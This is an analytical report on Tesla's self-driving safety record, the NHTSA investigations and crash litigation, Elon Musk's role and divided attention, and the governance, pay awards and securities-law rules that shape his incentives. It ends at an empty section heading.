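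NHTSA has only started to examine the robotaxis. It estimates that there are about 1,000 Cybercabs, and its audit covers, among other things, how much Tesla relied on treating some safety standards as inapplicable when it certified them. The petition about speeding in school zones included three video links. When NHTSA opened its review of the petition, it listed four incidents and no crashes or injuries. It has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

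Some investigations have ended without a recall. NHTSA closed one into sudden braking, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said that this did not rule out a defect. It closed another, into a feature for moving the car by remote control, after Tesla improved the software (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). Tesla's recall of nearly 3 million cars in August 2026 concerned doors that may be difficult to open after a crash, not driving software (Sinkewicz, *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors*, 2026).

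Reports of deaths continue. In September 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two cases in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported the death of Phillip Eastman, a school board member. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more fatal crashes. "Engaged" means only that the system was on, whether or not the software made a mistake, and Tesla has redacted the passages that might explain what happened.

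### The Benavides verdict and Tesla's defence

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash, concluding that the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. McGee, the driver, had already settled. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

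Tesla says the driver caused the fatal 2019 crash. It told Reuters that carmakers do not "insure the world against harm" from reckless drivers (quoted in Jalopnik, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*). The company also argued that references to Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom let the verdict stand, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

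The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla's appeal. In July 2026 they asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). This limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. They argue that excessive awards discourage innovations that benefit society.

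Tesla's broader defence is that its software makes driving safer overall. The company has pointed out on X that a computer never gets sleepy, and it says FSD is ten times safer than a human driver. Senators want it to prove that claim, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). If FSD prevents more crashes than it causes, restricting it could lead to more deaths. Even then, a better warning in fog would save more lives. Tesla also does not learn of every crash. Its cars report mainly those that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. The Office of Senator Markey points out that a very severe crash can also destroy the equipment that reports it.

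### Which safety choices Musk made himself

The clearest case is Tesla's decision to stop fitting radar in May 2021. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that Tesla engineers tried to talk Musk out of the change, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, and that he overruled them. Electrek often criticizes Tesla and does not name the engineers, but it also quotes private messages in which Musk explained the decision to its editor. He conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar made the system less safe.

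A simple calculation shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose a camera and a radar each estimate the distance to the car ahead, and their errors are independent, with variances *c* and *r*. The best weighted average of the two estimates has the variance

*cr* / (*c* + *r*),

which is always smaller than either alone. If *c* is 4 square metres and *r* is 1, the combined figure is 0.8. If glare then raises *c* to 100, the combined figure rises only to 0.99, while a car with nothing but the camera is left with 100. On paper, then, a second sensor always helps, and it helps most when the cameras are nearly blind.

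The formula assumes that the software gives each sensor the right weight. Ordinary car radar has trouble telling a bridge over the road from a stopped lorry on it, so the software may brake for the bridge or learn to ignore the lorry. This is roughly what Musk meant when he wrote that radar "reduces signal/noise". His argument is serious, and whether it holds depends on how often each kind of error occurs and how much harm it does. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any tests from before and after the change that compared performance in poor visibility.

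Musk's role in driver monitoring is less certain. In May 2018 he wrote on Twitter that Tesla had rejected eye tracking because it was ineffective, not because of its cost. He did not say who made that decision, but he knew of the main alternative to Tesla's hands-on-wheel check more than five years before the recall. More recently, when a user asked whether FSD now allowed texting at the wheel, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In another post he invited drivers to make espresso while the car drove itself. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether each of these posts implies more automation than the system has. The posts give a fair idea of what Musk wanted from the attention monitor, but they do not show that he set its rules.

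Musk often announces software releases himself. When the FSD update of October 2021 went wrong, he told users on Twitter within about a day that Tesla was withdrawing it. He also requested a 2016 video that presented a Tesla driving itself, according to a 2022 deposition by Ashok Elluswamy, then director of Autopilot software. Elluswamy said that his team had made the video and that it was not meant to show what customers could buy at the time. None of this proves that Musk has ordered a release against the advice of safety staff.

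Others do the daily work. Engineers such as Elluswamy have led the software teams, and NHTSA addresses its questions to Eddie Gates, Tesla's director of field quality. But Musk has a strong reason to stay involved. He has said that self-driving will decide whether Tesla is worth a lot of money or "basically zero", according to TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'*. He is therefore unlikely to neglect FSD as a whole, even if he neglects other things at Tesla.

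### Do the failures follow Musk's calendar?

Musk has run SpaceX for longer than he has run Tesla, so SpaceX alone cannot explain any decline in safety at Tesla, but the commitments he took on later might.

| Period | Musk's main commitments besides Tesla | Safety events at Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Until October 2022 | SpaceX | Key Largo crash (April 2019), end of radar (May 2021), start of Autopilot investigation (August 2021), recall of 11,704 cars (November 2021) |
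| October 2022 to December 2024 | SpaceX, Twitter (now X), xAI from 2023 | Recall of 362,000 cars (February 2023), fatal crash in poor visibility (November 2023), Autopilot recall (December 2023), softer camera alert (2024) |
| January to May 2025 | SpaceX, X, xAI, US government | NHTSA's questions about the planned robotaxis (May 2025) |
| June 2025 to May 2026 | SpaceX, X, xAI | Robotaxi launch (June 2025), Benavides verdict (August 2025), traffic-violation investigation (October 2025), wider visibility investigation (March 2026) |
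| From June 2026 | SpaceX as a listed company, including xAI | Cybercab launch and audit (September 2026), school-zone petition (October 2026) |

At first sight, the trouble with Tesla's driver-assistance systems seems to increase as Musk takes on more. In their Autopilot inquiry, NHTSA investigators reviewed 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, or about 8 a month, and 510 from the following year, or about 40 a month. Musk bought Twitter roughly two months into that year.

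Most of this jump could come from how NHTSA collected crash data. It studied video and data logs in depth for the earlier crashes, but the later ones came from carmakers' reports under the standing order, and NHTSA often had only Tesla's own account. It set aside nine of the 14 fatal crashes in the later group because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the evidence was unclear. Crashes in which the Tesla ran into something ahead made up 32% of the earlier group and 13% of the later one, which suggests that the two groups were not drawn from the same population of crashes.

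The number of crashes reported to NHTSA is the product of the miles people drive with the system on, the crashes per mile, and the share of crashes reported. A distracted chief executive would affect mainly the crashes per mile. But over the same years Tesla was selling more cars and giving more owners access to FSD, and the 2021 standing order raised the share of crashes reported. Musk's commitments also mostly accumulated, so they would have risen along with the crash count even if the two were unrelated.

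Musk's government work is a more useful test of whether distraction affects safety, because it ended. If distraction makes Tesla's software more dangerous within weeks, Tesla's crashes per mile should have been higher from January to May 2025 than in the months before and after. NHTSA may soon be able to check this, because it has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024 for each driving system. Tesla has not published those figures, so the public cannot check.

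Even with the mileage, the test would be weak. At the 2022 and 2023 rate, five months would bring about 27 crashes linked to Autopilot in which a Tesla hit something ahead. Chance could easily move that count by ten in either direction, so distraction would have to raise crashes by nearly 40% to be detectable. Tesla also updates the software every few weeks, and a resulting change in safety could hide the effect of distraction or be mistaken for it.

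The dates in the table are also hard to interpret because harm can come years after the decision behind it. Tesla dropped radar in 2021, and the fatal crash in poor visibility happened in November 2023, when Musk was also responsible for Twitter and xAI. The Benavides jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash. The timing of an investigation depends on the regulator, which may be slower to open one while the company's chief executive is working for the president.

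It is therefore better to look at when Tesla made its decisions than at when the crashes happened. Tesla rejected eye tracking and removed radar, two of the most disputed choices in its safety record, before Musk bought Twitter. The NTSB's warnings about inattentive drivers, which Tesla largely ignored for years, also came before the purchase. Tesla launched its robotaxis about three weeks after Musk left his government post, when he had more time for the company than in the spring.

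The best evidence that Musk was distracted is how long Tesla took to respond to safety problems, but the two cases that can be compared were very different. In October 2021, Tesla withdrew a faulty update within about a day and announced a recall ten days after the release. After the fatal crash of November 2023, it took seven months to start work on better detection software, and by then Musk had two more companies. The 2021 fault made cars brake for no reason, which affects many drivers at once and prompts immediate complaints. A single crash in bad visibility needs careful reconstruction, and Tesla has admitted that its crash data were incomplete. No public evidence suggests that the remedy was waiting for Musk.

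A busy chief executive may still concentrate on launches and features and neglect the more tedious parts of safety. Tesla's known weaknesses fit this fairly well. The company filed crash reports late, labelled its data poorly and removed a chime from a safety alert. But most full-time chief executives don't check data labels either, and someone else at Tesla should have been doing that however busy Musk was.

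### Close involvement and the lack of a veto

Musk's close involvement explains the radar decision better than distraction does. He heard the objection, could explain the trade-off in technical terms and overruled his engineers. More time at Tesla would not have changed his mind unless it had given him new evidence.

New evidence became available as radar improved. Electrek says high-resolution radar suitable for cars has been common for years, and its editor told Musk so in the same exchange of messages. Musk did not answer that point. An executive can study a question closely, decide it sensibly and then be too busy to return to it when the facts change. If Tesla's files show that engineers asked to reconsider radar after 2022 and were refused or ignored, the case that Musk was distracted would be much stronger. The document titled "Radar Saves Us" may be such a request or an old argument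 that Musk had already rejected.

The engineers who reportedly objected in 2021 could not stop the change. Tesla's directors had the power to overrule the chief executive, but there is no public sign that they ever considered the change. The NTSB could only make recommendations on driver monitoring, while NHTSA could have sought a recall. Tesla changed its software for nearly the whole US fleet after discussions with NHTSA, more than two years after the agency had opened its investigation.

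## Tesla's attempts to secure its chief executive's time through pay

Tesla's directors may never have discussed the removal of radar, but they have worked hard to keep Musk. In 2018 and 2025 they offered him awards of Tesla shares, each of record size, if the company met a series of targets. They wanted to motivate him and to make Tesla a better use of his time than his other companies.

Musk owned about 13% of Tesla in September 2025, so he gained about 13 cents from every dollar he added to its value. If he also owned 40% of a second company, an hour at Tesla would have to add about three times as much value as an hour there to earn him the same amount. An award that raised his Tesla stake to 25% would reduce that multiple to 1.6. The board would then not need to monitor his hours, because he would have his own financial reasons to spend time at Tesla.

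Such an award also encourages a chief executive to focus on the results it rewards. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when pay depends on only some parts of a job, stronger incentives can draw effort away from the others. If Tesla pays Musk for market value and software subscriptions, he has good reason to spend more hours at Tesla but little extra reason to spend them on fog detection.

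### The 2018 award and Tornetta v. Musk

Under the 2018 award, Musk could earn options in 12 portions, each covering about 1% of Tesla's shares. He earned a portion when Tesla reached both a higher market value and a new target for revenue or profit. The market-value targets ran from $100 billion to $650 billion. Tesla was worth $59 billion at the start, and Musk went on to earn options worth $56 billion, according to a Financial Times interview with Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm. Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025), a filing for shareholders, reprints the interview.

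Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued Musk and the directors over the award. In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled in his favour in *Tornetta v. Musk*. She held that Musk, who owned about 22% of Tesla when the board approved the award, had effectively controlled the company in matters of his own pay. Several of the people who negotiated the award for Tesla were close to him. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the compensation committee, was a long-standing friend, and another director, Antonio Gracias, had done business with Musk for many years and gone on holiday with his family. Tesla's general counsel, who ran much of the process, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. McCormick also found that shareholders had approved the award without proper information, because Tesla had described the key directors to them as independent.

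The defence argued that the award had kept Musk at Tesla and focused on it. McCormick was not persuaded, because Musk had no plans to leave and already stood to gain about $11 billion from his existing stake for every $50 billion that Tesla added to its value. The directors said they were buying his attention, but she noted that the award did not require him to give Tesla any set amount of time, because the board had never proposed such a term.

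McCormick cancelled the award. Tesla then asked shareholders to ratify it, on the recommendation of a special committee with one member, the director Kathleen Wilson-Thompson. They did so in June 2024, but in December McCormick refused to change her decision. A year later the Delaware Supreme Court restored the award. It held that cancellation was the wrong remedy because nobody could give Musk back the six years he had already worked, and it awarded one dollar in nominal damages. The justices did not decide whether McCormick had been right about the board.

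The award may well have been effective in its early years, when Tesla's value rose more than tenfold and Musk worked famously long hours on the Model 3. But by early 2021 the company's market value had passed the last market-value target, and the following year Musk bought Twitter. Once he had met most of the targets, the award gave him little further reason to stay at Tesla, beyond the value of the shares he already had.

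### The twelve tranches of the 2025 award

The board granted the next award on 3 September 2025. It covers 423,743,904 shares, about 12% of the company, in 12 equal tranches over ten years. As in 2018, Musk earns a tranche when Tesla reaches a set market value and meets enough operating milestones. Tesla's average market value must reach the target over both 30 days and six months, so a brief jump in the share price is not enough. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) contains the full contract.

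| Tranche | Market value | Operating milestones | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 trillion | Any 1 of 12 | None |
| 2 to 10 | $2.5 trillion to $6.5 trillion, in steps of $0.5 trillion | One more for each tranche | None |
| 11 | $7.5 trillion | Any 11 | Approved plan for succession |
| 12 | $8.5 trillion | All 12 | Approved plan for succession |

Four of the operating milestones concern products: 20 million cars delivered in total, 10 million active FSD subscriptions, 1 million robots delivered and 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation. The other eight are levels of adjusted yearly profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items, rising from $50 billion to $400 billion. Tesla has to earn the top figure in three separate years.

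The milestones vary widely in difficulty. The New York Times calculated that Tesla would need to sell an average of 1.2 million cars a year through 2035 to reach the 20 million milestone, fewer than the 1.8 million it sold in 2024. The highest profit target is more than 24 times Tesla's 2024 profit. Musk can meet the milestones in any order, so he could earn the first tranche by meeting only the car sales milestone, provided Tesla's market value also doubled.

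The targets are also defined somewhat loosely. Under the contract, FSD means any advanced driving system with "autonomous or similar functionality" in specified conditions, so subscriptions to the version that a driver must supervise appear to count. One-off purchases of the software also count as subscriptions, but free trials do not. A single Cybercab with a paid subscription could count towards the targets for cars, subscriptions and robotaxis.

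### One tranche in numbers

The value of a tranche depends on the share price. EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) puts a majority at 1.98 billion shares, which implies that Tesla had about 3.96 billion shares in December 2026. At that number, a market value of $2 trillion means a share price of about $505.

Suppose Tesla reaches this value and 10 million FSD subscriptions by 3 September 2028. Musk then earns the first tranche of 35,311,992 shares and can vote them at once. He has to stay until 3 March 2033, seven and a half years after the grant, before the shares are his to keep. On that day Tesla deducts $334.09 for each share, which was the price when it made the grant, so that he profits only from the rise since then. If the price is still $505, the tranche is worth

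35,311,992 × ($505 − $334.09) ≈ $6.04 billion

before tax. Musk can pay Tesla the $11.8 billion deduction in cash and keep all the shares, or give up enough of them to cover it and keep about 12 million. Either way he generally cannot sell the shares until September 2033, five years after he earned them.

If the share price in 2033 is $334.09 or less, the deduction equals the whole value of the tranche. The award therefore pays out like stock options, although Tesla calls it restricted stock. Wowak and colleagues linked stock options to product recalls, though the link was weaker for founders.

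The long wait is the design's strongest means of keeping Musk at Tesla. If he resigns in 2032, he loses every share he has earned. A tranche that he earns after September 2030 becomes his only in September 2035. Denholm told Bloomberg that separating the votes from the money in this way has "a huge retentive effect", according to a transcript that Tesla filed as another *Schedule 14A* (2025). It may well keep him in the post, but that would not settle how much time he gives it.

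### Safety and hours in the contract

None of the 12 milestones measures safety. Musk can earn shares without reducing crashes, avoiding recalls or satisfying a regulator. Tesla could meet the target of 10 million subscriptions with a driving system that fails in fog, and the robotaxi target counts vehicles in service regardless of how they drive.

Safety still affects the award indirectly. Tesla will need permission from many authorities to run a million robotaxis, and they may refuse if the product is dangerous. A scandal could also wipe out years of growth in the share price. But individual accidents cost little compared with the award's targets. The Benavides verdict of about $243 million is less than 0.5% of the lowest profit target. Musk therefore has a strong financial reason to avoid a disaster that would frighten investors or shut down the service, but little financial reason to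 fix a defect that injures a few people a year.

One clause could weaken even that protection. If an event outside Tesla's control seriously hampers the FSD, robot or robotaxi targets, Musk can earn tranches without meeting the usual number of operating milestones. The contract's examples include laws, regulations and enforcement policies that restrict how these products work or where they may operate. The waiver is available only after September 2028, and only if Tesla's market value has met the target on average over a full year.

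A restriction that NHTSA imposed because FSD could not see through glare might qualify as an event outside Tesla's control. Directors with no personal interest in the award would have to decide whether it did, given that Tesla had designed the software. The clause can also be defended on safety grounds, because a chief executive who stood to lose billions over a missed subscription target would have more reason to fight a regulator or rush a release. Still, Musk could miss a product target because the product was unsafe and be paid as if he had met it.

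The pay award does not set Musk's working hours. To stay eligible, he must serve either as chief executive or as an executive in charge of product development or operations, with the approval of the disinterested directors. He may run any number of other companies at the same time. Tesla and SpaceX are in talks about a merger. If it counted as a change in control, the tranches he had yet to earn would depend only on market value.

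Under the contract, the board can dismiss Musk for cause if he persistently and wilfully refuses to follow its reasonable directives, and he would then lose any earned shares that were not yet his to keep. The board could, for instance, direct him to attend a quarterly review of crash data. Tesla can also take back pay from the award under any clawback policy it adopts later, as long as the policy does not single Musk out. Tesla's summary of the award mentions clawback only for corrected financial accounts, but the directors could try to extend the policy to serious safety failures by any executive.

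### Politics and other companies

The board tried to secure more of Musk's attention in the negotiations. The special committee of Denholm and Wilson-Thompson met him at least ten times in 2025. According to the Financial Times, Tesla said in its proxy statement that the committee had received assurances that Musk's political involvement "would wind down in a timely manner".

Denholm made this sound less firm in interviews that September. She told The New York Times there was "no restriction on his free speech or his political views". When Bloomberg asked whether Musk had agreed not to join a party, take another government post or make donations, she replied that his personal politics were up to him. The Financial Times asked whether he could still found his planned America Party and collect his shares. Denholm declined to interpret the sentence and said 47 advisers had gone through the wording.

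Both statements can be true if Musk told the committee what he intended but did not bind himself to it. The contract contains no promise about politics. It also has a clause making it "the entire understanding of the parties" on the subjects it covers, which would make it hard to hold Musk to something he said in a meeting. If he returned to government for half of every week but remained Tesla's chief executive, he would still meet the service condition.

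The Wall Street Journal reported, citing Tesla's account, that Musk would not accept restrictions on his involvement in other companies. He also raised the possibility of leaving unless he received assurances about his 2018 pay and about reaching at least 25% of the votes. Denholm told the Financial Times that she considered his departure "a real possibility". A board that believes its chief executive may leave has little bargaining power. This probably explains the missing hours clause better than an accidental omission does, especially since McCormick had already pointed to the same gap in the 2018 award.

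Denholm also explained why she did not want such a clause. She told Bloomberg that Musk's work elsewhere benefits Tesla by bringing it resources and motivating him, though she acknowledged that this sounded "perverse". In her view the board should judge results: "It's not time that I measure, it's output." She said she had never worried about how much time Musk gave Tesla, even while he was in Washington. Yet she also said the plan was meant to get him to devote an "outsized proportion" of his time and energy to the company.

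Judging a chief executive by output is reasonable for car sales, which Tesla counts every quarter, but it works less well for safety. Crashes prevented by a good safety decision can't be counted, and the harm from a bad one may appear years later, as it did with the cameras. By then Musk may already have earned the tranche, and a milestone remains achieved once Tesla has met it.

### Votes as the price of attention

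Denholm says Musk wanted votes more than money. In an interview with Semafor that Tesla (2025) filed, she said the company would have been interested in a way to give him voting rights without the dollars. Musk has argued that he needs enough votes to fend off activist shareholders while Tesla builds robots and self-driving cars. Each tranche gives him roughly another 1% of the votes as soon as he earns it. Until then, Tesla's corporate secretary votes those shares in the same proportions as other shareholders vote theirs.

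Paying Musk in voting shares can weaken oversight. A bigger stake might help if he was distracted, by drawing him back to Tesla. But if he was attentive and chose badly, as critics of the radar decision believe, more votes would make him harder to overrule next time. Even all 12 tranches would not give him a majority, but many small shareholders don't vote, so a block of 25% or 30% would have much more influence than its size suggests.

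### Planning for a successor

Tesla has a large key-person risk, which is the danger of losing Musk or his attention. Denholm said investors asked her about succession more often than anything else. Companies usually address this risk by preparing others to take over, and a trained successor could also serve as Musk's deputy in the meantime.

To earn tranches 11 and 12 of the 2025 award, Musk must develop a framework for choosing the next chief executive, and the board must approve it in good faith. He can also satisfy the condition by staying on as an executive in charge of products or operations after Tesla appoints a new chief executive. The first ten tranches, which total about 10% of Tesla, require no succession plan, so the condition matters only once the company is worth $7.5 trillion.

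Denholm said that the board already had an emergency plan and a longer-term one, and that Musk took part in the discussions. She declined to describe the emergency plan. She also noted that Musk would be nearly 65 by the end of the award, when he might want to "ease back". The condition is designed for that later handover and does not address his absences before then. The board could have tied an early tranche to appointing a chief operating officer with power over releases, which would have given Tesla a deputy like Gwynne Shotwell at SpaceX.

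### The critics and the board's answer

In May 2025, while Musk was leaving his government post, a group of pension funds and other investors wrote to Denholm. They asked that any new pay plan require him to work at least 40 hours a week at Tesla, and they also wanted a succession plan and a limit on directors' outside commitments. The letter could embarrass the board, but the investors together held only about 7.9 million shares, around 0.25% of the company, which was too few to outvote it.

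A 40-hour clause would at least have committed Musk to a specific amount of time at Tesla, but he could easily have met it without any benefit to safety. He is known for working very long weeks, and he could spend 40 hours at Tesla on robots and advertising without looking at crash data. Someone would also have to record his hours, probably an employee who reports to him. A narrower term might address the problem better, such as requiring him to respond within two days to any safety warning that needs his decision, or to let a named deputy respond. There is no sign that investors or directors proposed such a term.

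In a letter of 2 October 2025, published by the Canadian investor association SHARE (2025), shareholders urged others to vote against the award, the equity plan behind it and all three directors up for election. They argued that most of the board had close ties to Musk, and that the plan gave these directors so much discretion that "shareholders cannot be confident of impartial treatment". They also complained of weak oversight and delays to FSD. Their concern about discretion has some merit, because the directors would decide whether Musk had met a milestone, whether an outside event excused him from one and whether his succession framework was good enough.

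Two weeks later, Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that recommends to large investors how to vote at shareholder meetings, published its *Proxy Paper* (2025). It opposed the award as "excessively dilutive", meaning that the new shares would leave existing holders with a smaller portion of the company. It also recommended votes against the equity plan and against Ehrenpreis and Wilson-Thompson. The objection to dilution concerns the size of the award, so an investor could accept that Tesla needed Musk's full attention and still think that 12% of the company was too much to pay for it.

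Tesla answered that it had no comparable alternative. In a letter dated 27 October, which Tesla filed, Denholm presented the vote as a choice about whether to keep Musk as chief executive and motivate him. She described the special committee's process as "rigorous" and "seven-month". She had earlier stressed that Musk would receive nothing unless Tesla met the targets, so shareholders would already be much richer when he was paid. Tesla cited 58 meetings of the board and its committees in 2024 as evidence of the directors' diligence. In an article of 20 October, Tesla (2025) told shareholders to "take back" their vote from proxy advisers.

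The number of meetings suggests that the directors work hard, but it doesn't show how many dealt with driving software. The directors' independence is also still disputed. McCormick had criticised Denholm's oversight as "lackadaisical", which Denholm rejected as "crap". Denholm has made more than $530 million from Tesla share options, according to the Financial Times. That gives her a strong interest in Tesla's success, and possibly also in avoiding a quarrel with Musk, whom many investors credit with that success.

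The board had reason to fear losing Musk. Tesla's value had grown to about $1 trillion under him, and a fall in the share price after his exit would hurt every shareholder, including those who signed the letters. The board's claim that it needed this particular award to secure his effort is weaker, because he already had a stake worth well over $100 billion and the board never had to show that a smaller award, or one with conditions on his time, would have failed.

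### Limits on outside board seats

Large investors have a standard tool against overcommitted directors that might have been expected to apply to Musk. Proxy advisers recommend votes against people who sit on too many boards. Under their 2025 policies, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest adviser, generally opposed directors with more than five seats at listed companies, and chief executives of listed companies with more than two seats besides the one at their own company. Glass Lewis generally allowed executives only one outside seat.

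These rules count seats on the boards of listed companies. Musk's other main companies were private for most of his time at Tesla, so SpaceX and xAI did not count towards his total, and neither did his months in government. When SpaceX listed in June 2026, his total rose to two, Tesla and SpaceX. That gives him one outside seat, whichever company is treated as his main one, which is within both advisers' limits.

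The advisers' rules count a second chief executive job as one ordinary directorship, although an outside director might spend a few hundred hours a year on a board and running a large company is a full-time job. The rules were a response to concern about professional directors who sat on many boards. Hardly anyone ran two large companies, so the advisers had little reason to cover that case.

Both advisers generally apply the limit only at the outside companies, because a vote against a chief executive at the company he runs could do that company more harm than good. Musk is an executive at both of his listed companies, so on a plain reading he is exempt at both. An adviser could close this gap by treating a second chief executive post as using up the whole allowance. Even then, investors could put pressure on him only at Tesla, because he has enough votes at SpaceX to re-elect himself.

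### The votes of November 2025 and December 2026

Tesla's shareholders approved the award on 6 November 2025 by a wide margin. The percentages below leave out abstentions and shares that brokers held but could not vote.

| Proposal | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 award | 1,892 | 565 | 77% |
| Equity plan | 1,943 | 515 | 79% |
| Re-election of Ehrenpreis | 1,595 | 859 | 65% |
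| Re-election of Wilson-Thompson | 1,924 | 529 | 78% |
| Re-election of Joe Gebbia | 2,141 | 311 | 87% |
| Yearly election of every director | 1,328 | 1,119 | 54% |
| Repeal of the 3% threshold for derivative suits | 611 | 1,821 | 25% |

Even if Musk voted all his own shares for the award, about 70% of the other votes were in favour. Many of these shareholders had presumably read in the newspapers that the plan set no hours, and they accepted Denholm's argument that Tesla was better off with part of Musk's time than with all of someone else's. The 35% vote against Ehrenpreis, whom McCormick had named as too close to Musk, suggests that a good number of them were less happy with the board.

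The last proposal in the table concerned a Tesla bylaw that lets only holders of at least 3% of the shares bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf. Tornetta, who held nine shares, could not have met that threshold, and neither could the investors who asked for 40 hours a week. Shareholders kept the bylaw, which left the terms of Musk's next pay package mostly to the board and to their own vote.

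That vote may become more favourable to the board. In September 2026 the SEC cleared a programme that automatically votes participating small investors' shares as Tesla's directors recommend, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*. At Tesla's delayed annual meeting on 3 December 2026, shareholders backed the executives' pay for 2025 in an advisory vote, which neither granted Musk a new award nor released any shares. His reported pay for 2025 was about $158.4 billion, but nearly all of it was the accounting value of share awards, not money he had received, according to 李 (2026) in *特斯拉股东支持马斯克薪酬，董事会主席获连任、称不能保证与SpaceX达成合并*.

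At the same meeting, shareholders re-elected Musk, Denholm and JB Straubel as directors. A majority had voted a year earlier for annual elections, but the board had not put that change on the agenda, and all three received three-year terms. Unless Tesla changes its rules or merges with SpaceX first, shareholders will next vote on Musk's seat in 2029.

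## The 2018 SEC settlement and what a chief executive may say about a product

Between elections, Tesla's shareholders depend largely on what Musk and the company tell them. US securities law regulates those statements much more closely than his working hours or Tesla's software. In 2018 the SEC used this law against Musk. The settlement requires a lawyer to approve some of his posts before he publishes them, a limit that neither of his pay awards contains.

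### What a listed company has to tell investors

A listed company and its executives may not mislead investors about a material fact. The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. It added in 1988 that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how probable the event is and how large it would be for the company.

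Suppose engineers see a 20% chance that a flaw in their software will lead to a recall and lawsuits costing $1 billion. The expected cost is $200 million. For a carmaker worth $5 billion, that is 4% of its value, and investors would certainly want to know. For a company worth $1 trillion, roughly Tesla's value when it granted the 2025 award, it is 0.02%. Deaths enter this calculation only through what they would cost the company, so a deadly defect can cost too little relative to the company's value for securities law to cover it. Courts don't apply a fixed percentage, however, and a flaw that threatened Tesla's permission to run robotaxis could well be material, because so much of the share price depends on them.

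A company has to disclose a material fact only if a rule requires it or if leaving it out would make something the company said misleading. For example, a carmaker that tells investors its cameras work in all weather may have to disclose that they failed tests in fog. If it had never discussed how the cameras perform in bad weather, it probably wouldn't have to mention those tests.

Several rules do require disclosure. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the text of filings, requires companies to discuss material risk factors and discourages generic ones. Item 407(h) requires the proxy statement to explain the board's role in overseeing risk and state whether one person serves as both chair and chief executive. Companies can usually satisfy Item 407(h) with a few sentences about committees.

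Rule 13a-15 requires disclosure controls, the internal procedures meant to ensure that what a company tells investors is complete, accurate and timely. News of a serious defect, for instance, should reach the top executives soon enough for them to decide whether to disclose it. With each annual and quarterly report, the chief executive signs a certificate that he has reviewed the report, knows of no material untruth in it and is responsible for the controls. Having to sign gives a busy chief executive a personal reason to read the report, but he can sign honestly if nobody has told him about a serious defect.

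None of these rules makes a company count its chief executive's hours, test a product for safety before release or publish the results of such a test. Yet the law does require comparable detail on other subjects. Since 2023, the SEC has required companies to describe how they oversee cybersecurity. Tesla's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) states that the audit committee receives quarterly updates on cybersecurity, and that the people who oversee it have more than 16 years of relevant experience on average. The report also has a heading for mine safety, marked "Not applicable", because a 2010 law requires mine operators to report safety violations and deaths to their investors. Carmakers have no equivalent duty to report deaths involving their driving software in these filings.

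In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance that would have companies disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI. The committee can only advise, and its proposal dealt more with companies' general use of AI than with the safety of particular products.

### "Funding secured"

On 7 August 2018 Musk told his 22 million Twitter followers that he could take Tesla private by buying out its public shareholders at $420 a share. He wrote that he had secured the funding and that only a shareholder vote remained uncertain. According to the SEC (2018), he had not discussed a price or other specific terms with any potential backer. Tesla's shares jumped more than 6% that day and reached a high of $387.46. Ten days later they closed at $305.50, 21% below that high.

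Tesla had told the market in 2013 that it would use Musk's Twitter account to announce material news, but it had no procedure for deciding whether a post contained something that belonged in its SEC filings, and no adequate way to check that his posts were accurate. The SEC therefore charged Tesla separately for its lack of disclosure controls.

Some observers blamed Musk's workload. He was running SpaceX as well as Tesla and had founded two more companies, and Tesla had no chief operating officer. The law professor Stephen Diamond argued that Musk could not keep running four companies at once, according to Fortune's *Tesla Board Torn Between Service to Shareholders and Iconic CEO* (2018). Musk told The New York Times that he "definitely did not get calls from irate directors" after the post. His spokeswoman later corrected this, saying that the lead independent director, Antonio Gracias,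 had contacted Musk and that Musk had agreed not to post about the deal again without talking to the board first.

Overwork may have contributed to the post, but the SEC treated the episode as a lack of control. Musk had made a major financial decision, and nobody at Tesla was responsible for checking it before 22 million people could read it. The remedies addressed that problem, and none limited his work at other companies.

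### What became of each term

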